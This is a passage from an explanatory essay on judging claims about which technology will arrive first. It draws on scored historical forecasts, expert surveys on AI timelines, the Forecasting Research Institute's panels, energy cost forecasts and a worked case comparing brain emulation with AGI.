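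The success rate was similar for short and long forecasts, at 34% for predictions ten years ahead and 37% for those more than 20 years ahead. Since the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year prediction and nine years on a thirty-year one, the typical error must have grown roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast, as the lognormal distribution in the first section assumes.

That makes it possible to estimate the spread σ. Among the technology predictions, 37% succeeded. If every technology arrives eventually and the predictions are right on average, this success rate implies a σ of about 0.64. If 30% of the technologies never arrive, σ is about 0.43. If A has a median of 10 years and B a median of 20, their arrival dates are independent, and σ is 0.64 for both, A has a 0.78 chance of arriving first. These figures are rough, but they are based on predictions that someone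 has checked.

Both studies found that predictions were too early about as often as they were too late. In the 2018 study, this finding covers only the 236 predictions that eventually came true. The other 187 in the analysis had not, and a prediction that something will happen by 2000 is too optimistic if it still hasn't happened in 2018. If half of the 236 came true late, adding the 187 means about 72% of all the predictions were too optimistic. Some of the predictions concerned quantities such as population, for which "late" means little, so the true share for technologies could be quite different.

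### Vague predictions and generous judges

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, so his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the 2018 study. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises. Many predictions are too vague to score. One, made in 1964, was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much easier to check.

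Some predictions are so unclear that they seem to describe technology that already existed. The 1964 RAND report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed they had misunderstood the prediction.

Vagueness is an even bigger problem for a claim about order, because a judge who already knows the outcome can adjust the criterion for each technology's arrival. If A reached the laboratory first and B reached the shops first, a sympathetic judge can call a prediction of either order correct.

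The success rate of Japan's national technology surveys depends heavily on whether partly realized predictions count. The government has run the surveys about every five years since the early 1970s, and assessors have checked which of the expected advances happened. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. About 20 years after each survey, only 28% of the topics in the first and 10% of those in the fifth appear to have come true completely. Including the 58% of topics that had come true in part raises the fifth survey's figure to 68%.

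The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reports that the share was about two thirds, again counting partial success, in the assessments carried out up to the time of the ninth survey, in 2010. When the institute reassessed the surveys from the 1990s, it first looked for public evidence and then asked experts about topics that it couldn't judge objectively. This procedure is sensible, but the results still depend a lot on how generous the experts were. The two-thirds figure is therefore not a suitable estimate of the chance that a technology will meet a strict arrival criterion.

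The inventor Ray Kurzweil's score depends even more on who is judging. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct", a score of 86%. Dan Luu, who scored well-known futurists in a blog post, checked the list Diamandis cited and got 7%. Neither score is definitive, but the gap is too large to ignore.

Kurzweil's errors also show that working from trends in computing doesn't guarantee accuracy. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil also fitted a curve to progress in computers, including a machine from before the silicon chip, and concluded that progress would keep accelerating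 when chip engineers widely expected it to slow. Unlike Albright, whose successful forecasts relied on trends that continued, Kurzweil assumed that trends would speed up.

Luu took the first group of futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and all of them did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the writer Patrick Dixon 10%. To find better predictors, Luu had to pick people from memory, so he probably included them because of their successes. The engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. His record is perfect partly because he chose easy questions, so it isn't comparable to the record of someone who predicted new inventions.

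Even in a study that doesn't pick its forecasters by reputation, many predictions can be impossible to verify. Mullins judged 761 predictions clear enough to assess but could verify only 435, of which 152, or 35%, succeeded. If all the unverified ones had failed, the success rate would be 20%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is likely. It may well be easier to confirm that something happened than that it never did, in which case 35% is too high.

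Muehlhauser adds that forecasters in these exercises rarely gave probabilities and often had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. A new claim may therefore deserve more trust than the old record suggests if the person making it would lose money or reputation by being wrong. These studies contain few forecasts of that kind, so it is unclear how much more trust such a claim deserves.

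### Experts who were too pessimistic

Most of the failures so far were predictions of things that didn't happen, but experts also expect some things later than they happen. In the 2018 study, the predicted events that did happen came about six years early on average, and one came 23 years early. This average is somewhat misleading because it leaves out everything that still hadn't happened by 2018. Still, the same experts were too hopeful about many technologies and too cautious about others.

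In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

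The philosopher Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, use such cases to argue that experts can be confident a technology is far away when it is almost here. If they're right, people shouldn't be very reassured when experts say AGI is distant.

Critics accept most of the facts but doubt that they show technology is hard to predict. Wright made his remark once, in private, during years of work on the problem, so it may have been a moment of discouragement rather than a considered forecast. Rutherford may have wanted to keep attention away from a dangerous idea. His speech also helped to provoke the discovery that proved him wrong, so his case may not show how accurate experts are when their forecasts don't affect the outcome. One reply is that Rutherford could hardly have foreseen what his speech would lead to, which makes technology look even less predictable.

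Fermi's case is the most interesting because someone asked him for a number. By a "remote possibility" he meant 10%. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so his estimate may have been reasonable even though the reactor worked. But most people take "remote" to mean far less than 10%, and a forecast that misleads its audience isn't much better than a wrong one. And even if the estimate was reasonable, Fermi was one of the world's leading physicists, and three years before the reactor worked he thought it probably couldn't.

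These cases may not be typical. People remember them because they are surprising, and nobody collects the cases where an expert called something remote and it stayed remote. Still, even selected examples set a minimum. If there are about 100 technologies as important as aircraft and nuclear weapons, then at least 2% of them took leading experts by surprise. That is a fair argument against treating an early arrival as impossible, but a minimum of 2% doesn't show that experts are usually too pessimistic.

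A better test would be to list important inventions, without regard to what anyone had said about them, and then look up the predictions. Until someone does this, the examples mainly support asking experts for numbers. The claim that A will come before B often depends on somebody's opinion that B is remote, which could mean a 1% or a 10% chance of arriving within the period. If the chance is 10%, B is ten times as likely to make the claim false.

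### Correcting a new claim with an old record

Suppose specialists expect A in 8 years and B in 12 (these numbers are invented). If both take longer than expected by the same factor, A still arrives first, as in the earlier example of a funding slump.

Now suppose that predictions in A's field have taken twice as long as expected and those in B's field only 1.1 times as long. The corrected medians are 16 years for A and 13.2 for B, so B is ahead. If σ is 0.64, as in the 2018 study, and the two dates are independent, A's probability of arriving first falls from 0.67 to 0.42.

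The order of the medians reverses when

kA / kB > mB / mA,

where kA and kB are the delay factors and mA and mB are the original medians. Here mB/mA is 1.5, so the forecaster doesn't need to know either factor exactly. It is enough to know whether A's field runs late by at least 1.5 times as much as B's.

A delay factor can be estimated by dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait for each past prediction and taking the median. The calculation must include predictions that haven't come true. Suppose nine technologies were each due in 10 years. Five arrived after 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 years, and four still haven't arrived after 30. The median wait is 12 years for the five that arrived, which gives a factor of 1.2, but 20 years for all nine, which gives a factor of 2. The four missing arrival dates aren't needed, because any wait over 30 years leaves the median at 20.

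The success rates in Albright's study measure the share of a field's predictions that came true by 2000, not how late the technologies were. If half came true, everything in the field may run a little late, or half the ideas may never work. A forecaster would account for lateness with a longer median time to arrival and for failure with a higher chance that the technology never arrives, and these changes can affect a claim about order differently. A forecaster who has only success rates is safer using the pair calculation for computing than converting the rates into a delay.

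A factor based on a few cases is also likely to be too extreme. The forecaster can correct for this by moving each field's factor part of the way towards the average for all fields. In the example, the two factors have a geometric average of 1.48. Moving each one halfway there (on a logarithmic scale) gives factors of 1.72 for A and 1.28 for B, and medians of 13.8 and 15.3 years. A is then the favourite again, with a 0.55 probability of arriving first. If the answer depends this much on how far the forecaster trusts the two records, they should probably call the order a toss-up.

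The factors have to match the kind of forecast as well as the field. The price extrapolations in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts were only slightly too optimistic, and only at long horizons. Doubling the wait in such a forecast because technologies have often arrived later than futurists predicted would make it worse. Specialists who know their field's reputation for delay may also have corrected their dates already.

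### Scoring the order instead of the dates

These studies score each prediction separately, by whether or when the event happened. Scoring order requires pairs, which can be formed by matching each prediction with every other prediction the same source made at the same time. The score is the share of pairs in which the technologies arrived in the predicted order. A source with no insight into the order should be right about half the time.

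Suppose a report from 1970 made these four invented predictions:

| Technology | Predicted | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1980 | 1992 |
| Q | 1985 | 1990 |
| R | 1990 | 2001 |
| S | 1995 | not yet |

All four predictions fail Mullins's 30% rule. But of the three pairs in which both technologies have arrived, two came in the predicted order (P before R and Q before R). The three pairs that include S also count as correct, since P, Q and R have arrived and S has not. The report's order was therefore right for five of the six pairs, which suggests that a source can still be worth consulting about order even if its dates are useless.

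Getting the order right is more impressive if the report expected the technologies two years apart than if it expected them thirty years apart, so the score should group pairs by the ratio of their predicted waits. It should also separate pairs within one field from pairs across fields, where different delay factors can reverse the order. The number of pairs overstates the evidence, because many pairs share a prediction. The 236 predictions that came true in the 2018 study could form 27,730 pairs, but one badly wrong date would affect 235 of them.

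Muehlhauser notes that both Mullins studies come with spreadsheets of the forecasts, and that the 2012 one also shows how the researchers evaluated them. Someone could use these to estimate the correlation between arrival dates, which separate forecasts for A and B can't reveal. If the errors are independent and σ is 0.64, pairs of technologies in which one predicted wait is twice the other should arrive in the predicted order about 78% of the time. A rate of 86% would suggest a correlation of about 0.5.

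## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Many new technologies have no price, no agreed measure of progress and no record of past predictions to score, so forecasters ask specialists when they expect the technology to arrive. But the estimated date can depend heavily on who answers and how the researchers phrase the question.

The best example of an expert survey is the series run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

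### From individual answers to one date

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The other half estimated the probability that it would be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person's answers gave three points on a curve of probability over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The aggregate date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

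The date when the average of respondents' probability curves reaches 50% can be far from the average of their individual 50% dates. Suppose one respondent has a median of 10 years and another has a median of 90, both with constant hazard rates. The average of their medians is 50 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after 25 years, when the first respondent gives an 82% chance that the technology has arrived and the second gives 18%.

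Averaging the curves is useful because the result reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. A large sample measures the average opinion precisely, but that is not evidence that the opinion is right.

The two question formats produced very different answers. The 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years away among respondents who supplied years and 34 among those who supplied probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in their preprint that nobody knows which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

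A forecaster might take A's date from a survey that used one format and B's from a survey that used the other. B could then look twice as far away as A, even if specialists believe the same about both technologies. With a spread of σ = 0.8 and independent dates, that difference alone would give A a 0.73 probability of arriving first.

### Every task and every occupation

The 2023 survey included two closely related milestones. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

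Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, and according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the gap is still there:

| Year of answers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
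|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They put the two questions to different random subsets of respondents, so they can't check whether any individual would have given such different dates. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Considering hard examples may have made full automation seem further away.

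The preprint suggests two other explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. In either case they were predicting two different events, and the gap between the dates might be real. But the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

The formula for the probability of arriving first doesn't help here. Lognormal curves through the 10% and 50% dates of the 2023 survey have spreads of about 1.4 for tasks and 1.5 for occupations. Treating the dates as independent then gives a 0.75 probability that machines will be able to do every task before they can do every occupation, an order that makes little sense under the survey's definitions.

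Suppose a separate survey gives another technology, B, a 50% date of 2070. AI comes first by 23 years if the forecaster uses the question about tasks, but B comes first by 46 years if the forecaster uses the question about occupations, even though both AI dates come from the same survey. A gap between the dates for two technologies therefore can't support a claim about their order if a change of wording could produce a gap that large. To find out how much wording changes the dates, researchers have to ask the question in more than one way, which few surveys do.

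Using the same wording for A and B may help, because a format that makes every wait look twice as long doesn't change their order. But some wording effects don't cancel out. For example, the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" has no equivalent in a question about batteries.

Definitions also change as people pass them on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap of about 69 years as a warning about wording. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a reader who applied the 2047 date to the review's definition would be dating the wrong milestone.

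### Who answered, and when

For its newest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. At a 10% response rate, if half of respondents hold an opinion, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

The real uncertainty is probably much smaller. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they could compare, but people with strong feelings about the future of AI may still have been more likely to reply. Portfolio also reports that the newest sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals where AI Impacts looked for participants.

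The mix of respondents can affect the forecast date. In a 2023 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A survey that recruited mostly in one region could therefore change the predicted order of two technologies whose dates are only a few years apart.

The timing of a survey matters too. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the 50% date for every task moved 13 years earlier. If A's date had come from 2023 and B's from 2022, A could have gained a 13-year lead just because its specialists answered later. The newest survey has a similar problem, since its respondents answered in December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts published the results.

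Answers about specific tasks were steadier. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average. Most of these tasks seemed less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Still, people are more likely to picture the same thing when a milestone is concrete.

A looser definition can bring the date forward to the present. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five. This small online poll is weak evidence about AI. Its percentages are also shares of respondents rather than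 probabilities, since the 22% could be certain that AGI exists while everyone else is certain that it doesn't.

### A date with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel answers new questions over time, so the institute can track how members' opinions change. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

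These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it had. Multiplying 0.8 by one half gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This figure is rough, since the two medians may come from different people. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. With a spread of σ = 0.64, the estimate from Mullins's long-range forecasts, that happens in about 2055. A rival technology with an unconditional median of 2052 would therefore be three years ahead of AGI, though someone who overlooked the condition would place it two years behind.

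The panel's date is also later than the 2042 date in the newest AI Impacts survey, even though the panel answered about 16 months later and its definition leaves out physical work. The difference could come from who answered, the condition, the high 90th-percentile bar, or the word "occupation". The survey would support a claim that AGI will arrive before a technology expected in 2046, but the panel would contradict it.

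### The dispute over a percentage

An earlier question to the same panel caused a dispute about what the answers meant. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of panel members would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

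Bouchard (2025) made two objections in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. One was that even the "slow" description was ambitious. It included AI that could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Offering this as the slowest option might lead people to expect more progress.

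Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the institute's report, replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard answered that you can't measure the effect of a question's wording if you've asked it in only one way. Bouchard is right, and the two sets of dates from AI Impacts show how large such an effect can be. But the objection doesn't show that the panel's answers were too high, since nobody had tried another version of this question.

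The other objection was that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose you think A has a 60% chance of arriving before B, and that everyone will agree afterwards on which came first. The panel's vote for A will then be either 100% or 0%. Your expected value is 60%, but the most likely result is 100%, and the question doesn't make clear which to give. Now suppose you know what will happen, but the arrival criterion is so vague that the panel will split 60 to 40 for A. You would then answer 60% despite having no uncertainty about the technologies.

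Murphy defended the method as a way to reward accurate answers to questions that have no objective result. But the institute accepted that it had described the numbers wrongly. It left the numbers unchanged and corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose rapid progress. The later AGI question avoids this problem because its outcome, whether most members agree, is either yes or no and so can have a probability.

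Bouchard also mentions an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy considered this a problem specific to small probabilities. The problem still matters for claims about order, because they can depend on a small chance that B arrives very early or that A never arrives.

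### How accurate experts have been

Expert forecasts are useful only if they add something to a simple trend. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this on six energy technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and the two main types of machine that make hydrogen from water. The paper compared forecasts from structured expert surveys and from four trend models with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts were made. The models were based on Wright's law or the generalised Moore's law, and each used only data available at the time of its forecast.

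The models' medians were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often. The experts' ranges were often too narrow. Ranges that are too narrow make the technology expected to arrive first seem more certain to do so than it is.

Six related technologies are a small sample, and Rupert Way, one of the researchers, also develops trend models. The team warned against concluding that models are better in most cases, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a co-author's institute. Experts and models both overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. The researchers suspect that new policies and markets changed the whole energy sector. A shared cause like this can make forecast dates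 wrong without changing the order in which technologies arrive.

The choice between experts and models can still change the predicted order of arrival. In Meng and colleagues' 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the models predicted lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies, which firms build from many small standard units, and higher costs for less modular ones. If A is modular and B is a large plant built on site, A will look better against B in a trend model than in an expert survey.

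Expert surveys and trend extrapolation can both underestimate how fast a technology's cost will fall, as the example of wind power shows. In *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, Beiter, Wiser and colleagues repeated a 2015 survey in 2020. Costs had fallen so fast that the experts now expected wind power in 2050 to cost half of what the 2015 survey had predicted. According to a Berkeley Lab summary, actual costs were even below the level to which the 2015 experts had given a 10% chance. Extrapolating the long-term trend for onshore wind would also have overestimated costs, because they had fallen two to four times as fast with each doubling of capacity as that trend implied.

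In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters 172 questions across several fields. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the forecasts erred in opposite directions on AI and climate technology.

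The participants underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given an 8.6% probability to this happening by then, and superforecasters had given 2.3%. Across this question and three language-model benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters gave them 10%.

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected too much from climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000. The actual figure was 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

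A claim about order suffers most when forecasts are too optimistic about one technology and too pessimistic about the other. In 2022, the superforecasters thought machines were as likely as not to remove at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and considered it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal level by mid-2025. Their forecasts therefore favoured carbon removal, but AI reached gold-medal level when the latest full-year figure for removal was 3% of the target. This pair isn't typical, because it combines two of the largest errors, but it shows that a skilled panel can get the order wrong when the technologies come from different fields.

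Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. So a forecaster who asks specialists should ask several, combine their answers, and still compare the result with a trend if one exists.

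### Whether specialists favour their own field

If specialists expect their own technology too soon, a forecaster who asks A's specialists about A and B's specialists about B will get two dates that are too early, perhaps by different factors. In *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and technology foresight* (2004), Gunther Tichy analysed an Austrian technology survey and found that people who rated their own expertise highest tended to be the most optimistic. He thought this was because they were personally involved in the technology and underestimated how hard it would be to bring into use. However, their greater optimism was a mistake only if the less optimistic respondents were closer to the truth.

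In the tournament, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their optimism made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Moving every expert's date later to correct for enthusiasm would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse.

Experts aren't always the most optimistic forecasters. On the institute's 2026 panel, the experts' conditional date for AGI was three years later than the superforecasters'. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Those company heads are close to the technology, but they also have products to sell. Portfolio also reports that the public expects less progress than the experts do on 71% of the questions.

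Knowing a field well can also make its problems look harder. When AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey named a job that would be among the last for machines to take over, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, which got 91 answers to healthcare's 56. They may understand the difficulties of their own work better than those of nursing, or they may simply think highly of what they do.

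One remedy is to ask both groups about both technologies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's specialists expect A in 8 years and B in 15, while B's specialists expect A in 14 and B in 9. Using only each group's answer about its own field gives 8 years for A and 9 for B. Averaging both groups' answers for each technology on a logarithmic scale gives 10.6 years for A and 11.6 for B. A comes first either way, but with all four answers the forecaster can see that the groups disagree about the order, each putting its own technology first.

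### Asking for the order directly

A claim about order is easier to defend if one panel gives both dates in the same format, because dates from separate surveys are hard to compare. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* had to standardise the answers of 169 experts from 16 surveys before analysing their estimates for five energy technologies.

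The panel should also give the probability that A meets its criterion before B does. This is the quantity the forecaster wants, and it contains information about correlation that separate dates leave out. It also makes it possible to check the answers against each other. For any year t,

P(A first) ≥ P(A by t) − P(B by t).

The reason is that whenever A has arrived by year t and B hasn't, A has come first. If a panel member gives A a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and B a 25% chance, their probability that A comes first has to be at least 35%. An answer of 20% would contradict the dates, whatever the shapes of the distributions and whatever the correlation. Swapping A and B gives the matching upper limit:

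P(A first) ≤ 1 − [P(B by t) − P(A by t)].

These limits catch only clear contradictions. A forecaster can learn more by working out what else a person must believe for their answers to be consistent. Suppose someone gives medians of 10 and 20 years with spreads of 0.8, and a probability of 0.9 that A comes first. If the dates were independent, the probability would be 0.73. A probability of 0.9 requires a correlation of about 0.77 between the dates. The forecaster can then ask which shared causes the person has in mind. If the person can't name any, they are probably overconfident about the order.

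If the same person had answered 0.4, they might be allowing for the possibility that A never arrives. If the dates are independent and B is certain to arrive, they would have to put the chance that A never arrives at about 45%. They may well believe this, but a survey that asked only for the two medians would not have shown it.

Panels can also include milestones that logically depend on each other. In 2023 the 50% date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, three years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. This order is a reason to ask what respondents meant by "every task", although the two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since machines could be better mathematicians than people without having solved such a problem.

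People may adjust one answer to fit another they have just given. To check for this, researchers can ask half of the panel for the order of arrival first and the other half for the dates first. If the two halves disagree about the order of arrival, the researchers should report both results.

### Asking specialists about what they know

Someone who understands a technology may know little about what happens after it leaves the laboratory. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) proposes gathering judgements over several rounds from both technical specialists and people who understand public policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, the researchers helped forecasters think systematically about the nontechnical factors that could shape a technology's future.

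Savage and colleagues suggest that this approach might improve forecasts, but they haven't shown that it does. It is most likely to help when arrival means wide use. For a laboratory demonstration, the people in the laboratory probably know most of what matters. If arrival means a demonstration for A and wide use for B, leaving out the policy experts could make the forecast for B too early and barely change the forecast for A.

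Specialists can also describe the technology instead of predicting its cost. Sievert and colleagues developed a method in 2024 in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers can then look at how quickly costs fell for existing technologies with similar ratings. For example, the cost of solar panels, which are simple and nearly identical everywhere, has fallen quickly, while the cost of nuclear plants, which are complex, has not fallen quickly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) cites evidence that costs generally fall less with each doubling of capacity when a technology has a more complex design or needs more customisation.

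Geothermal power shows why it can be better not to ask experts about cost. In 2024, the International Energy Agency used expert estimates to project that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Mueller and colleagues collected data on all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years, 206 of which had cost records, and found that costs had risen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity (90% confidence interval 3% to 41%). Developers used the best sites first, and every new site has different rock.

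The high hopes are partly for two newer designs, which depend less on natural underground water. Mueller and colleagues had experts rate these designs by their characteristics, and concluded that in suitable places costs might fall faster than for older plants, but that a rapid worldwide fall like solar's was unlikely. Nobody can check this forecast yet, but it takes account of the drilling and customisation the new designs still need.

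The ratings can show a difference large enough to support a claim about order. Suppose A resembles technologies whose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, B resembles ones whose cost falls 5%, and both need to halve their cost. A needs about three doublings, or 9 times its current cumulative production. B needs more than thirteen, or over 11,000 times. Unless B starts from a tiny base and its production grows far faster, a forecaster could be fairly confident, without knowing either date, that A will halve its cost first. The method can't help when the obstacle is getting the technology to work at all, because then there is no production to double.

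## A worked case: brain emulation or AGI first

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people will run human brains on computers before anyone builds another kind of cheap AGI. He still held this view in 2024, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, though researchers tend to expect the opposite order. Neither technology has a price or an agreed measure of progress, so assessing the claim requires nearly every kind of evidence described so far.

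### What has to arrive

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's behaviour, while an emulation must also produce that behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could be a convincing simulation of the writer. If you asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model's answer would probably be made up, whereas an emulation would contain the memory.

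A suitable arrival criterion for emulation is that a research group scans one person's brain and runs a program built from the scan at normal human speed for a month. During that month the program must hold conversations, learn new things and recall private events that the group could not have known about otherwise. The criterion describes a laboratory demonstration, so it sets no condition on price.

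Some forecasts use a less demanding standard. Max Schons, the physician who led the work on the report, expects the first emulations to be generic, built from the combined data of many brains and therefore without any particular person's memories or personality. A date for a generic emulation is probably too early for this criterion.

For AGI, a convenient choice is the question about the first general AI system that Anthony (2020) wrote for the forecasting website Metaculus. Among other things, it requires a single system to reliably pass a two-hour test in which judges question it through text, images and audio and try to tell it apart from a person, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold.

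The AGI criterion has to exclude emulations. Otherwise, a working emulation would count as AGI, because it would be as good at intellectual work as the person it came from, and emulation could not arrive before AGI.

### Recording brains, mapping them and running them

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulation. Researchers have to record how neurons behave in a living brain, map the connections between them, and build a model that runs. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) adds a simulated body and environment to the requirements.

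Researchers can now record data from neurons about a hundred times faster than when the roadmap was published. The best optical methods record about a million neurons in a mouse 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, and a human brain 17.2 trillion.

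A hundredfold rise in 17 years is a doubling every 2.6 years. If that continued, recordings would cover a mouse brain in about 24 years and a human brain in about 50. But predicting dates this way repeats the mistake of extending the triple product to a date for fusion. Light doesn't reach deep into brain tissue, and electrodes damage it, so researchers can't cover a whole brain with more of the same equipment. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not happen until late this century, if at all.

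No method has recorded over 90% of an animal's neurons at once while picking out each electrical pulse, even in small animals. Slower recordings reach about 80% of the neurons in a zebrafish larva, half of those in the worm *C. elegans* and 2% in a mouse. For large brains, researchers will probably have to infer how neurons behave by examining their structure and chemistry after death. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

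Researchers have made more progress on wiring maps. Mapping the first worm, in work published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron, an average fall of 12% a year. Researchers have completed maps of worms and fruit flies, but the largest piece of mouse brain they have imaged is about a cubic millimetre.

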